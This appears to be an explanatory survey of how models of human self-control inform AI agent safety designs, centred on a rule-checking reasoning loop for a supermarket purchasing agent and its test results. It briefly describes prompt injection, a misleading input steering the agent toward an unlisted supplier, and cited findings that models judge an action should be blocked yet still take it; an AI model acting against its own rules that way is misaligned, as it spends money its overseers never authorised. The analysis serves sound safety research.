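# Neurocognitive analogies in AI safety: what models of human self-control can and cannot justify

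## Human self-control and language-model agents: the background

Neurocognitive analogies in AI safety compare how people control their own behaviour with how AI systems work. They mostly concern AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text) connected to tools and memory so that it can take actions over many steps, such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied for decades how people stop themselves from doing what they shouldn't, and some designers of agents hope to borrow from that work.

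An employee about to send a $45,000 order to a supplier remembers that orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval, so she stops and asks her manager. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does much the same for a supermarket chain. The agent is instructed to go through its rules before it acts. Faced with a $45,000 order, it cited the $10,000 limit, reasoned that no revision of its plan would make the order permissible, and passed the decision to a manager, who approved the order.

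A psychologist could name the mental abilities the employee used and say roughly which parts of the brain support them. Diamond (2013) points out in *Executive Functions* that stress and lack of sleep impair these abilities, so the psychologist could also say that either would make the employee likelier to slip. Nobody expects an agent to need sleep, so some of what is true of the employee plainly isn't true of the agent. Other things may be true of both, but the fact that both stopped at the same order doesn't help us tell which ones.

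### Executive function

Executive function, also called executive control or cognitive control, is the set of processes that let a person follow a goal or rule despite habit, impulse or distraction. Diamond lists three core components (inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility) and argues that people build reasoning, planning and problem-solving from them.

Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress a strong or automatic response in favour of another. A widely used laboratory measure is the Stroop task, in which participants see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "green" in red ink, and have to name the ink. Years of reading have made the word hard to ignore, so they answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. In a go/no-go task, participants press a button for every stimulus except one. Diamond thinks this task is unusual, since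 most tests of inhibition require people to hold back one response and give another. She also notes that researchers disagree about whether some of these tasks, including the Stroop, measure inhibition at all.

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. Fessenden (2023), in *Executive Function and Efficient Information Processing*, says it lets people keep a rule in mind while deciding how to act, and gives the example of a hand game for small children. When the adult shows a finger, the child has to make a fist, and vice versa. Three-year-olds find this very hard, and four-year-olds do much better. The game taxes two components of executive function at once, because the child has to remember the rule and resist the urge to copy the adult.

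The remaining component, cognitive flexibility, is the ability to change one's approach when the situation changes. In card-sorting tests, the examiner says only "yes" or "no", and participants must work out from these answers that the rule has changed, for example from sorting by suit to sorting by number. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain just behind the forehead, tend to keep using the old rule. People who do well on tests of one of the three components tend to do well on tests of the others, but the correlations are too weak for a single ability to explain all the scores.

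Fessenden's comparison of the prefrontal cortex to a company's chief executive is handy but makes the region sound more unified than it is. Banich, Haber and Robbins (2024), in *The Frontal Cortex*, describe a patchwork of subregions, including an orbitofrontal part that deals with the value of rewards and a dorsolateral part (towards the top and side) that is central to working memory and cognitive control. Diamond (2025), in *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, argues more narrowly that people usually need the dorsolateral part only when a task demands working memory and inhibition at once.

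Diamond's work with infants also shows a gap between knowing and doing. From about seven or eight months, a baby who watches someone hide a toy can find it. If the experimenter then hides the toy somewhere else, in full view, the baby often reaches back to the old place. Sometimes a baby looks at the correct place while reaching for the wrong one. Diamond argues that the baby remembers where the toy is but cannot yet suppress a movement that worked before. People past infancy have milder versions of the same trouble. The fact that a person can recite a rule correctly is therefore weak evidence that she will follow it, and anyone who takes the comparison with agents seriously should have the same doubt when an agent recites one.

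None of this explains how the brain detects that it needs control. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that most theories left this to a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed instead that some part of the brain monitors for conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. When people have to name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red, for example, the word activates one answer and the ink activates another. The monitor detects this conflict and signals the control systems, which then strengthen their influence on processing, in this case by favouring the ink over the word. The proposal fits some otherwise puzzling results. People show less interference in a Stroop task when mismatched words are frequent than when they are rare, and in speeded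 tasks they slow down after making an error.

Botvinick and colleagues attributed the monitoring to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Brain scans show more activity there when a word and its ink color conflict. However, in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) found no sign among 176 patients with brain injuries that Stroop performance depends on this region.

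Agent designers face a version of the homunculus problem. They can avoid it by requiring the agent to check the rules before every action, as the sample instructions in Bandara and colleagues do. But if they require the check only before "consequential" actions, something has to identify those actions, and if it misses one, the check doesn't run.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, which many writers call System 1 and System 2. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which fast thinking supplies a default answer and slow thinking may or may not intervene to change it. Evans and Stanovich had both helped to popularise the idea of two systems, but they gave up the labels because they suggest two specific systems in the brain. They write instead of Type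 1 and Type 2 processes, and define Type 2 by its heavy use of working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thinking, which means working through a possibility while keeping it separate from what one believes is real. Slowness, consciousness and rule-following often accompany Type 2 thinking but do not define it, and Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that slow thinking always gives the right answer. Other psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process, and *Old Wine in a New Bottle* mentions proposals to combine them into one. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, being long and proceeding step by step is not enough to make a model's written reasoning "System 2".

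### Self-control and self-governance

Even if the employee stopped at the $10,000 limit only because she was afraid of losing her job, and thought the limit was silly, she still showed self-control, which in Diamond's usage means resisting temptation and not acting on impulse. Self-governance, which is more demanding, means directing one's own conduct by rules or values one has adopted, without being forced.

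Philosophers disagree about what it means to take on a value. Harry Frankfurt held, at least in his early work, that people govern themselves when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he did not want it is therefore not governing himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* summarises Michael Bratman's view as being that a self-governing person's motives conform to policies she has adopted.

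On either account, the policies or desires could be bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that someone who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself. An argument that an agent is safe because it governs itself would therefore need a further premise about the values it governs itself by. The supermarket agent's pause may be self-control, but the pause alone doesn't show whether anything in the agent corresponds to endorsing the limit.

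### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a very large network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these weights, first so that it predicts text well and then so that its output is more like what they want, often with the help of people's ratings of its answers. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in text and produces more text a small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

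The model receives most of the information specific to a job as text. The company that sets up the purchasing agent writes a system prompt with standing instructions about the agent's role and the rules it should follow. This prompt goes into the context window, the text the model can draw on when producing its next output, along with the task, any records the agent has looked up and what it has written so far.

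Many models then write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer or action. For the $45,000 order, the trace might contain the amount, the limit and the conclusion that a manager has to decide. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names an action and its details, such as "submit order" with a supplier and a sum. Ordinary software, rather than the model, carries out the action and puts the result back into the context window, and the cycle begins again.

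That arrangement gives developers three places to put a rule. One option is to train it into the weights. Bandara and colleagues object that this makes obedience only probable, and that a model trained this way can behave differently in different contexts.

Developers can also write the rule into the prompt, where a manager can read it and change it without retraining the model. In the supermarket system, a small program looks up the rules that apply before each call to the model and places them at the head of the system prompt. The model doesn't retain the rules between sessions, so it relies on this text each time. The rules also share the context window with everything else the agent reads, which allows prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a message or document that steers the model away from its instructions.

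The remaining place is separate software between the model and its tools, commonly called a guardrail. A guardrail for the purchasing agent could refuse any order above $10,000 that had no approval on file, whatever the reasoning trace contained. But it would allow five $9,000 orders to the same supplier unless its programmers had anticipated this. An employee who understood why the limit existed would see the problem at once. Much of the appeal of having an agent reason about its rules is the hope that a model would see it too.

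### Three uses of an analogy

In an analogy, the source is the system people already know something about (here, humans), and the target is the system they want to draw conclusions about (here, AI agents). Researchers use the comparison for different purposes, some of which require far more of it than others.

The least demanding use of an analogy is to suggest a hypothesis. Diamond's infants, who look at one place and reach for another, might prompt a researcher to ask whether agents state rules correctly and then break them. She can test that directly on agents, whether or not infants and language models share any internal mechanisms. If the hypothesis is wrong, she has lost only the effort of running an experiment.

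An analogy can also suggest a design. *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models* presents the split between fast and slow thinking as a possible design for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. Bandara and colleagues call human self-governance a "blueprint" for their agent. A design can be good even if the analogy that inspired it is loose, but engineers still have to build the system and test how it performs.

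Most of the dispute over neurocognitive analogies is about using them to support claims that a system is safe. Bandara and colleagues, for example, cite research on organisations reporting that people who have internalised a rule follow it more reliably than people who obey because someone is watching. They argue that an agent that reasons about its rules is structurally like a person who has internalised them, and "for the same reasons" they expect it to behave more robustly than an agent with an external filter. Because the evidence is about employees, it supports this conclusion about software only if whatever makes the employees reliable is also at work in the agent.

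An experiment on young children, which Diamond describes in her 2013 review, illustrates how easily that condition can fail. Children make fewer impulsive mistakes if an adult gets them to wait before responding, apparently because the urge to respond fades if nobody acts on it for a while. Diamond had thought that children used the time to work out the right answer. She and the proponents of the rival explanation tested this together by giving preschoolers a guessing game to play during the wait, which left them no chance to think about the task, and the children still did well. A pause of that kind would do nothing for an agent, because a language model's output depends on the text it receives and not on how long the software waits before running it. Making the agent write out its reasons before it acts may well help, but the evidence for that has to come from agents, because the children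 improved with little or no reasoning about the task.

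## The view that human self-governance is a blueprint for safe agents

Companies let employees spend large sums without approving every payment. This mostly works because employees know the rules, think before they do anything serious and ask a manager when they are unsure. Bandara and colleagues, who built the supermarket agent that stopped at the $45,000 order, want agents to work the same way. They object that the usual safety measures all operate outside the agent's own decision. Guardrails intercept an action after the agent has chosen it, training happens long before the action is known, and audits come too late to prevent it.

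Modeling agents on human self-governance has practical advantages. A language model can read the same rulebook as an employee, including the reasons for each rule. Older software couldn't, so programmers had to turn every rule into exact conditions, and the reason was usually lost. If models can use the reasons, companies can reuse what they already know about writing policies, dividing up authority and deciding which decisions belong to a manager. After an action, managers can read the agent's reasoning to see why it treated the action as allowed. Most of these advantages come from the model's ability to read, though, and don't depend on anything inside it working like a brain.

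### The mapping

Bandara and colleagues claim more than that. They pair parts of human self-governance with parts of an agent, roughly as follows.

| In a person | In the agent |
|---|---|
| The brain, as the source of reasoning | The language model |
| An impulse to act (System 1) | The action the agent first intends to take |
| Working memory | The context window, which holds the rules |
| Deliberation (System 2) | Written reasoning about whether the action is allowed |
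| Cognitive flexibility | Revising the action and checking it again |
| Inhibitory control | The compliance check, which can stop the action |
| Asking a manager | Passing the decision to a human reviewer |

Proponents regard this mapping as functional, not metaphorical. They know that a language model has no prefrontal cortex, but they claim it does the same job in an agent that the brain does in a person, because both use rules to determine whether an action is permissible before it is taken. A mechanical heart valve likewise contains no living tissue but does the job of a natural one.

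But surgeons trust mechanical valves because engineers have measured how they open and close under the pressures found in a heart. The right place in a diagram of the heart would not have been enough. Some rows of the table need little support of this kind. Asking a manager is almost the same act in both columns, since a message goes to a person who then decides. The row on inhibitory control assumes much more. In a Stroop task, inhibition holds back an answer that years of reading have already set in motion. The agent's check produces a written verdict, which helps only if the model's next action follows it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that three models could correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it.

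### The reasoning loop and the $45,000 order

The design centres on what Bandara and colleagues call the Pre-Action Governance Reasoning Loop, which has four stages that an agent is supposed to go through before every consequential action.

In the first stage, the agent identifies what it intends to do. Here the procurement agent intends to submit a $45,000 order to a supplier on the company's verified list. Bandara and colleagues liken this stage to the moment when fast thinking has produced a candidate response that slow thinking has not yet examined.

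Next comes the retrieval of the rules that apply. The rules sit in four layers, modelled on the way a large company has policies for everyone, for a department and for a particular job:

- Global rules apply to every agent in every workflow. In the supermarket system, one of them forbids irreversible actions, including purchase orders, without explicit human confirmation. Another requires a reasoning trace for every pass through the loop.
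- Workflow rules apply to all the agents in one process. Orders above $10,000 need human approval, and agents may contact only suppliers on the verified list.
- Agent rules apply to one agent. The procurement agent may draft orders but may not submit them without going through the loop and, where applicable, getting human approval. The agent that forecasts demand may read records but not change them.
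- Situational rules switch on under particular conditions. While a supplier disruption lasts, a human has to review every decision to substitute one supplier for another, whatever the order is worth.

An action must satisfy every layer that applies to it, and if two layers conflict, the broader one takes precedence. A more permissive rule at the agent level therefore could not exempt the procurement agent from the $10,000 limit.

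In the third stage, the agent reasons in writing about whether the rules permit the action. At this stage, it concluded that no revision could make the $45,000 order compliant. The order was both above the limit and irreversible. In the fourth stage, the agent decides whether to proceed, correct the plan and go through the loop again, or escalate by stopping and handing the decision to a person. Bandara and colleagues call for escalation when no revision could make an action compliant, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is unsure whether the rules allow it. The $45,000 order met the first two conditions, so the manager received a description of it, the rules that had triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning.

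The software behind this is simpler than the loop looks in the diagram. A program looks up the rules based on the agent, the workflow and the current conditions, and it finishes before the model has produced any intended action. The sample version of the loop is four numbered instructions in the system prompt. "Inhibitory control" here therefore means that the model writes ESCALATE instead of a tool call because its instructions require it. That may be adequate, but there is no separate inhibitory component to examine.

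Bandara and colleagues also use research about people to advise on how to write the rules. They recommend giving a reason for each rule, telling the agent what to do where possible instead of only what to avoid, and being specific. They state that an agent will comply more consistently with a ban on sending out user data if the rule explains that this violates privacy. This would be easy to check by running the same scenarios with and without the explanation. They give a reason for their own $10,000 limit but not for their restrictions on individual agents, and they don't compare the two.

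### The test

Bandara and colleagues tried the loop on four scenarios from the supermarket's supply chain, running each one ten times with different wording.

| Scenario | Correct outcome | Correct decisions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
| Submit a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Correct the plan | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
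| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

The agent made the correct decision in 38 of 40 runs, or 95%, and the loop added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. That delay hardly matters in a process whose steps take seconds or minutes. The accuracy figure needs more care, because 40 runs is a small sample. A Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a margin of error on a proportion. If the observed proportion is p in n runs, the ends of the interval are

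(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 83.5% to 98.6%. The result is therefore compatible with an agent that gets one decision in six wrong, and also with one that gets one in seventy wrong.

Even this interval overstates how much the runs show, because the formula treats them as 40 independent problems when they were four problems in ten wordings each. At best, the interval describes how the agent would handle new wordings of the same four situations. For the high-value order alone, nine correct decisions out of ten give an interval of about 60% to 98%.

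Bandara and colleagues also report perfect escalation precision: all 19 of the agent's escalations were warranted. They are right that this matters, because managers who receive too many needless alerts stop reading them. But precision leaves out the cases the agent should have escalated and didn't. These are captured by recall, the share of cases needing escalation that were escalated. Twenty runs called for escalation (ten large orders and ten supplier replacements) and the agent escalated 19, so recall was 95%, with a Wilson interval of about 76% to 99%. Recall matters more to a company worried about unauthorised spending. If a supermarket chain placed 1,000 orders above the limit in a year, an agent with 95% recall would fail to refer about 50 of them to a manager.

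The scenarios were also easier than they look. Because the global rule requires human confirmation for every purchase order, the agent could have ignored the $10,000 limit and still made the right decision about the $45,000 order. No scenario involved a small order, or a large order split into several small ones. A split order would have been a particularly good test, since an agent allowed to revise its plans might present five $9,000 orders as a correction to its plan.

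A short conventional program could have got all 40 decisions right. It would let the agent read data, hold every purchase order for approval, replace any supplier missing from the verified list with one that was on it, and hold all substitutions during a disruption. None of this requires understanding why the rules exist. Bandara and colleagues see such understanding in the unverified-supplier scenario, where a user's deliberately misleading input pointed the agent towards a supplier that wasn't on the list. They argue that the agent applied the rule's purpose to a situation the rule did not explicitly cover. But the rule allows contact only with suppliers on the list, so it does explicitly cover this situation. The agent resisted the misleading input in nine runs out of ten, which is some evidence that it followed a clear rule under mild pressure, but not that it extended the rule to a new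 case.

### The missing comparisons

To find out what the loop contributes, researchers would need an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component and see what changes. Bandara and colleagues ran the system without governance, but they report that run only as a baseline for the added time and give no accuracy figure for it.

The most informative comparison would be with an agent that has the same seven rules in its prompt but no instructions to go through the loop. A capable model that reads "orders above $10,000 need human approval" may well ask for approval without being told to reason in four stages. If it asked as often as the agent with the loop, the loop would add only a written record and a short delay. The record might still be worth having, but it would not make the agent safer when it acts.

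A fair test of whether the neuroscience contributes anything would compare the loop with a check that somebody designed without thinking about brains. Removing the brain vocabulary from the prompt would not test this, because the sample instructions contain none and never mention inhibition or working memory. If the neuroscience helped, it did so earlier, by leading the designers to a loop they would otherwise have missed.

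Crosley describes one such design in *Self-Governing Agents*, which Bandara and colleagues credit with anticipating several aspects of their framework. Crosley, a software developer, came to the idea after an automatically generated shortcut for publishing blog posts bypassed a citation check and a post went out unverified. Crosley's system loads the rules relevant to each task into the agent's context, much as the supermarket system does. It also uses separate scripts to block actions that break the rules, because in Crosley's view written instructions are "necessary and insufficient". Ordinary engineering experience was enough to produce a good part of the blueprint, as well as an external check, which Bandara and colleagues treat as a backup for deployments that need certainty.

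The obvious alternative to the loop is software enforcement. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language in which users write rules that consist of an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, makes the agent wait for the user to confirm. A rule for orders above $10,000 would have the same form. Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, with delays measured in milliseconds. Bandara and colleagues discuss these results and argue that such rules cannot handle situations nobody wrote them for, while an agent that reasons about its rules can. The supermarket test provides no evidence that rules an agent applies to itself hold up better, because it didn't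 compare the two approaches.

The supermarket system as it existed before the loop would have been an even closer baseline. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as already having human approval gates, so no agent could confirm a supplier order without explicit human validation. The original agents also had to justify every purchase order in writing. If the gates worked as described, the old system would have stopped the $45,000 order in all ten runs, including the one where the new loop failed to escalate it. The loop might still improve on the gates, for instance by sparing managers from approving trivial actions, but showing this would require results from both systems.

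Such comparisons are feasible. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on 50 airline customer-service tasks and counted how many it completed correctly in all four attempts. It completed 23 with the company's policy in the prompt, 25 when it also had to review its own actions, 26 with checks written in ordinary code, and 29 with a separate model reviewing each action. The self-review condition, which is the closest to the loop, gained two tasks over stating the policy alone.

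### The limits its authors concede

Bandara and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Because the agent's decisions can vary from run to run, they recommend adding deterministic software where a company needs certainty. The agent depends on someone supplying the rules well each time, and the system has no dedicated protection against prompt injection. They also tested only one workflow in one industry.

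Bandara and colleagues argue that where such limits mark a difference between people and models, they make the analogy more precise instead of invalidating it, because each one shows where the design has to compensate. This is sensible as advice to engineers. An employee remembers the $10,000 limit from one day to the next and the model doesn't, so the system supplies the limit every time. Someone who began by thinking about employees might notice this gap sooner.

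The argument is much weaker if the analogy is supposed to be a reason for trusting the agent. Research on people who have internalised a rule studies people who retain it, whereas this agent has to be given the rule again before each action. Supplying the rule in the prompt may be a good remedy, but somebody has to measure how well it works, because the research on employees then provides little evidence about it. Each difference that needs a remedy of this kind makes the human evidence less relevant.

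Bandara and colleagues also apply the analogy to the agent's two wrong decisions. In both runs, the agent had the correct rules and identified the problem in its trace, but still reached the wrong conclusion. They compare this to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of their own standards. The comparison is suggestive, but if correct decisions are taken as evidence that the agent governs itself as people do, and wrong ones as evidence that it fails as people do, no result could have counted against the analogy.

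Researchers could test the comparison by giving the agent several hundred ambiguous requests, half of which the rule allows and half of which it forbids, and counting the mistakes in each direction. People who talk themselves out of a rule usually do so to get something they want, so their mistakes should tend to be too permissive. An agent that merely found the wording confusing should sometimes be too strict as well. Both of the supermarket agent's errors were permissive, which fits moral disengagement, but two errors are far too few to tell the explanations apart.

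### Alignment as neural integration

Someone else could study the same brain and arrive at a very different design. *Do We Still Need Scientists?* (Barak, 2026) starts from the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion, memory and drives such as hunger and fear. The neocortex, the outer tissue that supports language and long-term planning, later expanded around these structures without replacing them. Barak describes patients who became unable to make decisions after damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex that links the two systems. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio explains this by arguing that emotional signals normally mark which outcomes matter, and that reasoning cannot do this by itself.

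Barak suggests that AI is now a further layer on top of human thinking, and that people have to give it what the limbic system gives the neocortex. A proposal to treat alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human interests) as "neural integration" builds on this idea. Its proponents want AI to be a cognitive layer that stays answerable to human motives and emotions. They distinguish behavioural compliance, in which an AI does what people tell it, from structural accountability, in which human values shape its processing throughout. They argue that emotional signals in the brain influence which plans a person considers, rather than only approving or rejecting plans that the cortex has finished.

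By this standard, a manager who first sees the purchasing agent's $45,000 order when it arrives for approval is involved too late. Her worries about cash, or about relying too heavily on one supplier, should have affected which orders the agent considered. The reasoning loop also counts as behavioural compliance, because the agent forms an intention and only then compares it with the rules. The loop uses reasoning to restrain an impulse, whereas the neural-integration proposal uses human feelings to restrain a powerful reasoner that might otherwise pursue the wrong things very competently.

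Barak models the connection between people and AI on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), the region that Botvinick and colleagues proposed as the brain's conflict monitor. Barak writes that a chat window falls short of this model: "It transmits. The ACC computes." A better interface would record a person's values and earlier positions, point out where the AI's output departs from them, track how reliable the AI has been on different subjects, and slow things down when the stakes are high. Barak acknowledges that nobody has fully built such an interface. The proposal to treat alignment as neural integration has also not been tested in an experiment, so it has even less direct support than the loop, which is supported by 40 runs.

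The supporting neuroscience is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Neuroscientists have substantially revised the old picture of a brain built in separate layers, a point conceded in the neural-integration proposal, and the patients Cipolotti and colleagues studied cast doubt on one of the functions usually attributed to the anterior cingulate. A more serious problem is that the cortex and the limbic system share a body, and neither can survive without it. A company's purchasing agent would keep running if its manager left, and a much more capable AI system might need people even less. If the shared body is what keeps the cortex answerable to the limbic system, copying only the connection between them would leave out the cause of that control.

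Both designs could still contain good ideas. Involving a manager early might prevent bad orders that a check at the end would miss, or it might just take up more of her time. We can't tell which from the brain, because it contains both the arrangement that Bandara and colleagues copied and the one that Barak copied. A company could find out by giving the same purchasing tasks to two agents, one with the manager's priorities built into its planning and one with a check before it acts, and comparing their bad orders.

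## The view that the brain is a working example whose mechanisms can be copied

Bandara and colleagues matched the parts of a person to the parts of an agent according to the jobs they seem to do. Many people keep to a rule even when they could profit from breaking it and nobody is watching, and labeling a line in a prompt "inhibitory control" does not explain why. Other researchers want to know what happens in the brain to make people behave this way, and then perhaps to build the same thing into a machine.

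The case for trying to copy the brain's mechanisms is that people are the only known general intelligences, and many of them act on values they have learned. Newborns have no views about how to handle a company's money, but some process turns them into employees whom a company can trust with it. Researchers could study that process in billions of people.

### Human values as neglected evidence

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their colleagues had neglected the human brain as evidence. Theorists often worked on idealised agents such as AIXI-tl, which is defined mathematically and would need an impractically large amount of computing power. They might ask how to make such an agent keep valuing diamonds after its model of physics had changed. Turner and Pope objected that nobody knew whether studying that question would help us understand real systems.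 The question of how people come to value things in the real world certainly has an answer, because people do it.

Turner argued in related work that genes can't specify most of what people value. A genome can't describe a particular person's family; it can only build fairly crude reward circuits. Yet most people come to love their families, and most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it killed someone they loved. Some process during a person's lifetime turns crude rewards into specific values. If researchers understood that process, they might not have to specify in advance everything an AI should care about.

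Turner and Pope are interested in how one brain learns, which is a different process from natural selection. They have to assume that this kind of learning can work without a human body and a human childhood, and that engineers could reproduce it. Their argument doesn't depend on people being good on average, or on AI systems evolving as animals did. Pope has himself criticized some evolutionary analogies. His prize-winning 2023 essay, described in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, rejects the use of human evolution as evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and abandon human values.

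Defenders of the argument want to do better than copying the average person. Choosing the best of n people takes log₂ n bits of selection, where each bit halves the pool, so the kindest person in a thousand is only about 10 bits from a typical one (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, they argue, the process that produces kindness probably has room to go much further. The arithmetic is right, but it measures how rare such a person is, not how much kinder anyone could be. The tallest person in a thousand is also about 10 bits from the median, and that doesn't show that people could grow much taller.

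A critic raised the more worrying possibility that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power, since they treat animals much worse. Defenders replied that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that some people care deeply about animals. These cases show that a powerful mind can care about a weak one. The defenders also objected that the critic was reasoning by analogy, without knowing the mechanism. That is fair, but the defenders don't know the mechanism either, so they can't tell whether it would still work in a system far more powerful than any parent.

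### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on the brain's training signals since 2016, explains it plainly in Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes. It produces innate reactions and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

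For the employee with the $45,000 order, the model would work roughly like this:

1. Her cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll send this order now".
2. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors predict how the steering subsystem will respond to the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each trained to predict one signal, such as the one for crying or for goosebumps. One of them predicts valence, an overall measure of how good or bad the thought is.
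3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about such things as pain and hunger, and settles the actual valence. Usually this matches the prediction, but it can differ. If an animal is short of salt, for example, the prospect of a salty taste can make a thought attractive even though past experience predicts something unpleasant.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can start to control her movements. If it is low, the thought vanishes and the cortex produces another, perhaps "I'll ask my manager first".
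5. The same signals train the rest of the system. The assessors get better at predicting, and the cortex gets better at producing thoughts with high valence.

The assessors are meant to explain how learned concepts can trigger innate reactions. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The steering subsystem helps to produce the shame, but it contains no concept of a scientist, since evolution could not have anticipated the profession. In Byrnes's model, an assessor begins with connections from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps the ones that help it predict an innate reaction. Laughter may develop this way. A baby laughs at a hint of danger when it is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo, and over the years more and more abstract situations trigger the same response.

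This account of self-control is very different from the one behind the reasoning loop, in which Bandara and colleagues use deliberation to check impulse. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to locate a person's considered values in the learning subsystem and her urges in the steering subsystem. In his model, a hunger striker's appetite and her love of freedom each depend on both subsystems, even if she attributes the first to instinct and the second to reason. The employee likewise asks her manager because the thought of asking has a higher valence than the thought of going ahead. An agent that copies only her final check copies none of the motivation behind it. Training may have given the language model some substitute for her motives, but we couldn't learn what it is from research on her brain.

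### The brain's training signals

Marblestone divides modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. Training signals determine what a system learns to do. For a language model, they might come from how well it predicts the next word and how people rate its answers. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but barely explored training signals, so that is where they are most likely to learn something from neuroscience.

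Marblestone reasons that survival and reproduction would be useless as training signals, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Evolution instead produced many intermediate rewards, for play, exploration, company and much else. These rewards differ between species even where the learning machinery is similar, which he thinks is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception.

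He cites several findings in support. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the genes specify the steering subsystem in detail and leave the cortex to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate.

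The songbirds are the best evidence, because researchers can observe in them a reward that depends on something the bird has learned. The variety of cell types is weaker evidence, since the brainstem and hypothalamus might need many kinds of cell just to regulate breathing, temperature and hormones. None of the findings shows how a person comes to value honesty. Marblestone himself says that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details and that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

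The theory also matters to AI safety only if engineers end up building AI like a brain. Byrnes expects them to, because he thinks language models will not scale to true general intelligence and researchers will converge on systems that learn continuously, plan with a model of the world and have some equivalent of a steering subsystem. If he is right, somebody will have to choose these systems' innate drives, and it would help to know which drives make people kind. He suggests working out the human social drives, editing them and building the result into AI. Marblestone accepts that the theory has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

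### The NeuroAI roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), including Marblestone, is the most thorough attempt to turn this general view into a research programme. The first version assessed seven ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, and a revision added an eighth, the evolutionary curriculum. Mineault and colleagues looked for ways to improve safety without making AI much more capable. They assessed the proposals in words, without scoring or ranking them.

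| Path | What researchers would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model how animals' senses work and why they are hard to fool | Feasible in mice and monkeys, speculative in people |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain activity, body and surroundings | Progress likely, but the safety benefit is hard to evaluate |
| Detailed brain models | Simulate individual neurons and their connections | Perhaps the most direct route to human-like AI, but much of the data is missing |
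| Cognitive architectures | Build formal models of the mind from separate modules | Within reach of current technology, but expensive |
| Brain data | Fine-tune AI on recordings of brain activity | Promising for vision, with little work so far on language |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI on tasks in roughly the order in which animals evolved to solve them | Should generalise better, but the tests are still plans |
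| Loss functions | Infer what the brain's learning optimises | Promising, but current methods can't identify the right answer |
| Interpretability | Study AI with methods from neuroscience | Already useful, though AI researchers may have absorbed most of the insights |

The two most confident verdicts, on cognitive architectures and the evolutionary curriculum, come from the people proposing those paths, who wrote the sections themselves.

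A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents the world, reasons and chooses actions. Its modules are separate and have clear interfaces, so engineers could in principle inspect each one, which they can't easily do with a language model. Past architectures explained only a few laboratory tasks, and experts had to build them by hand over many years. The roadmap proposes training three large models instead. One would predict behaviour across many experiments, another would turn that behaviour into readable programs of what people might be thinking, and a third would find ways to run those programs with limited time and computing power.

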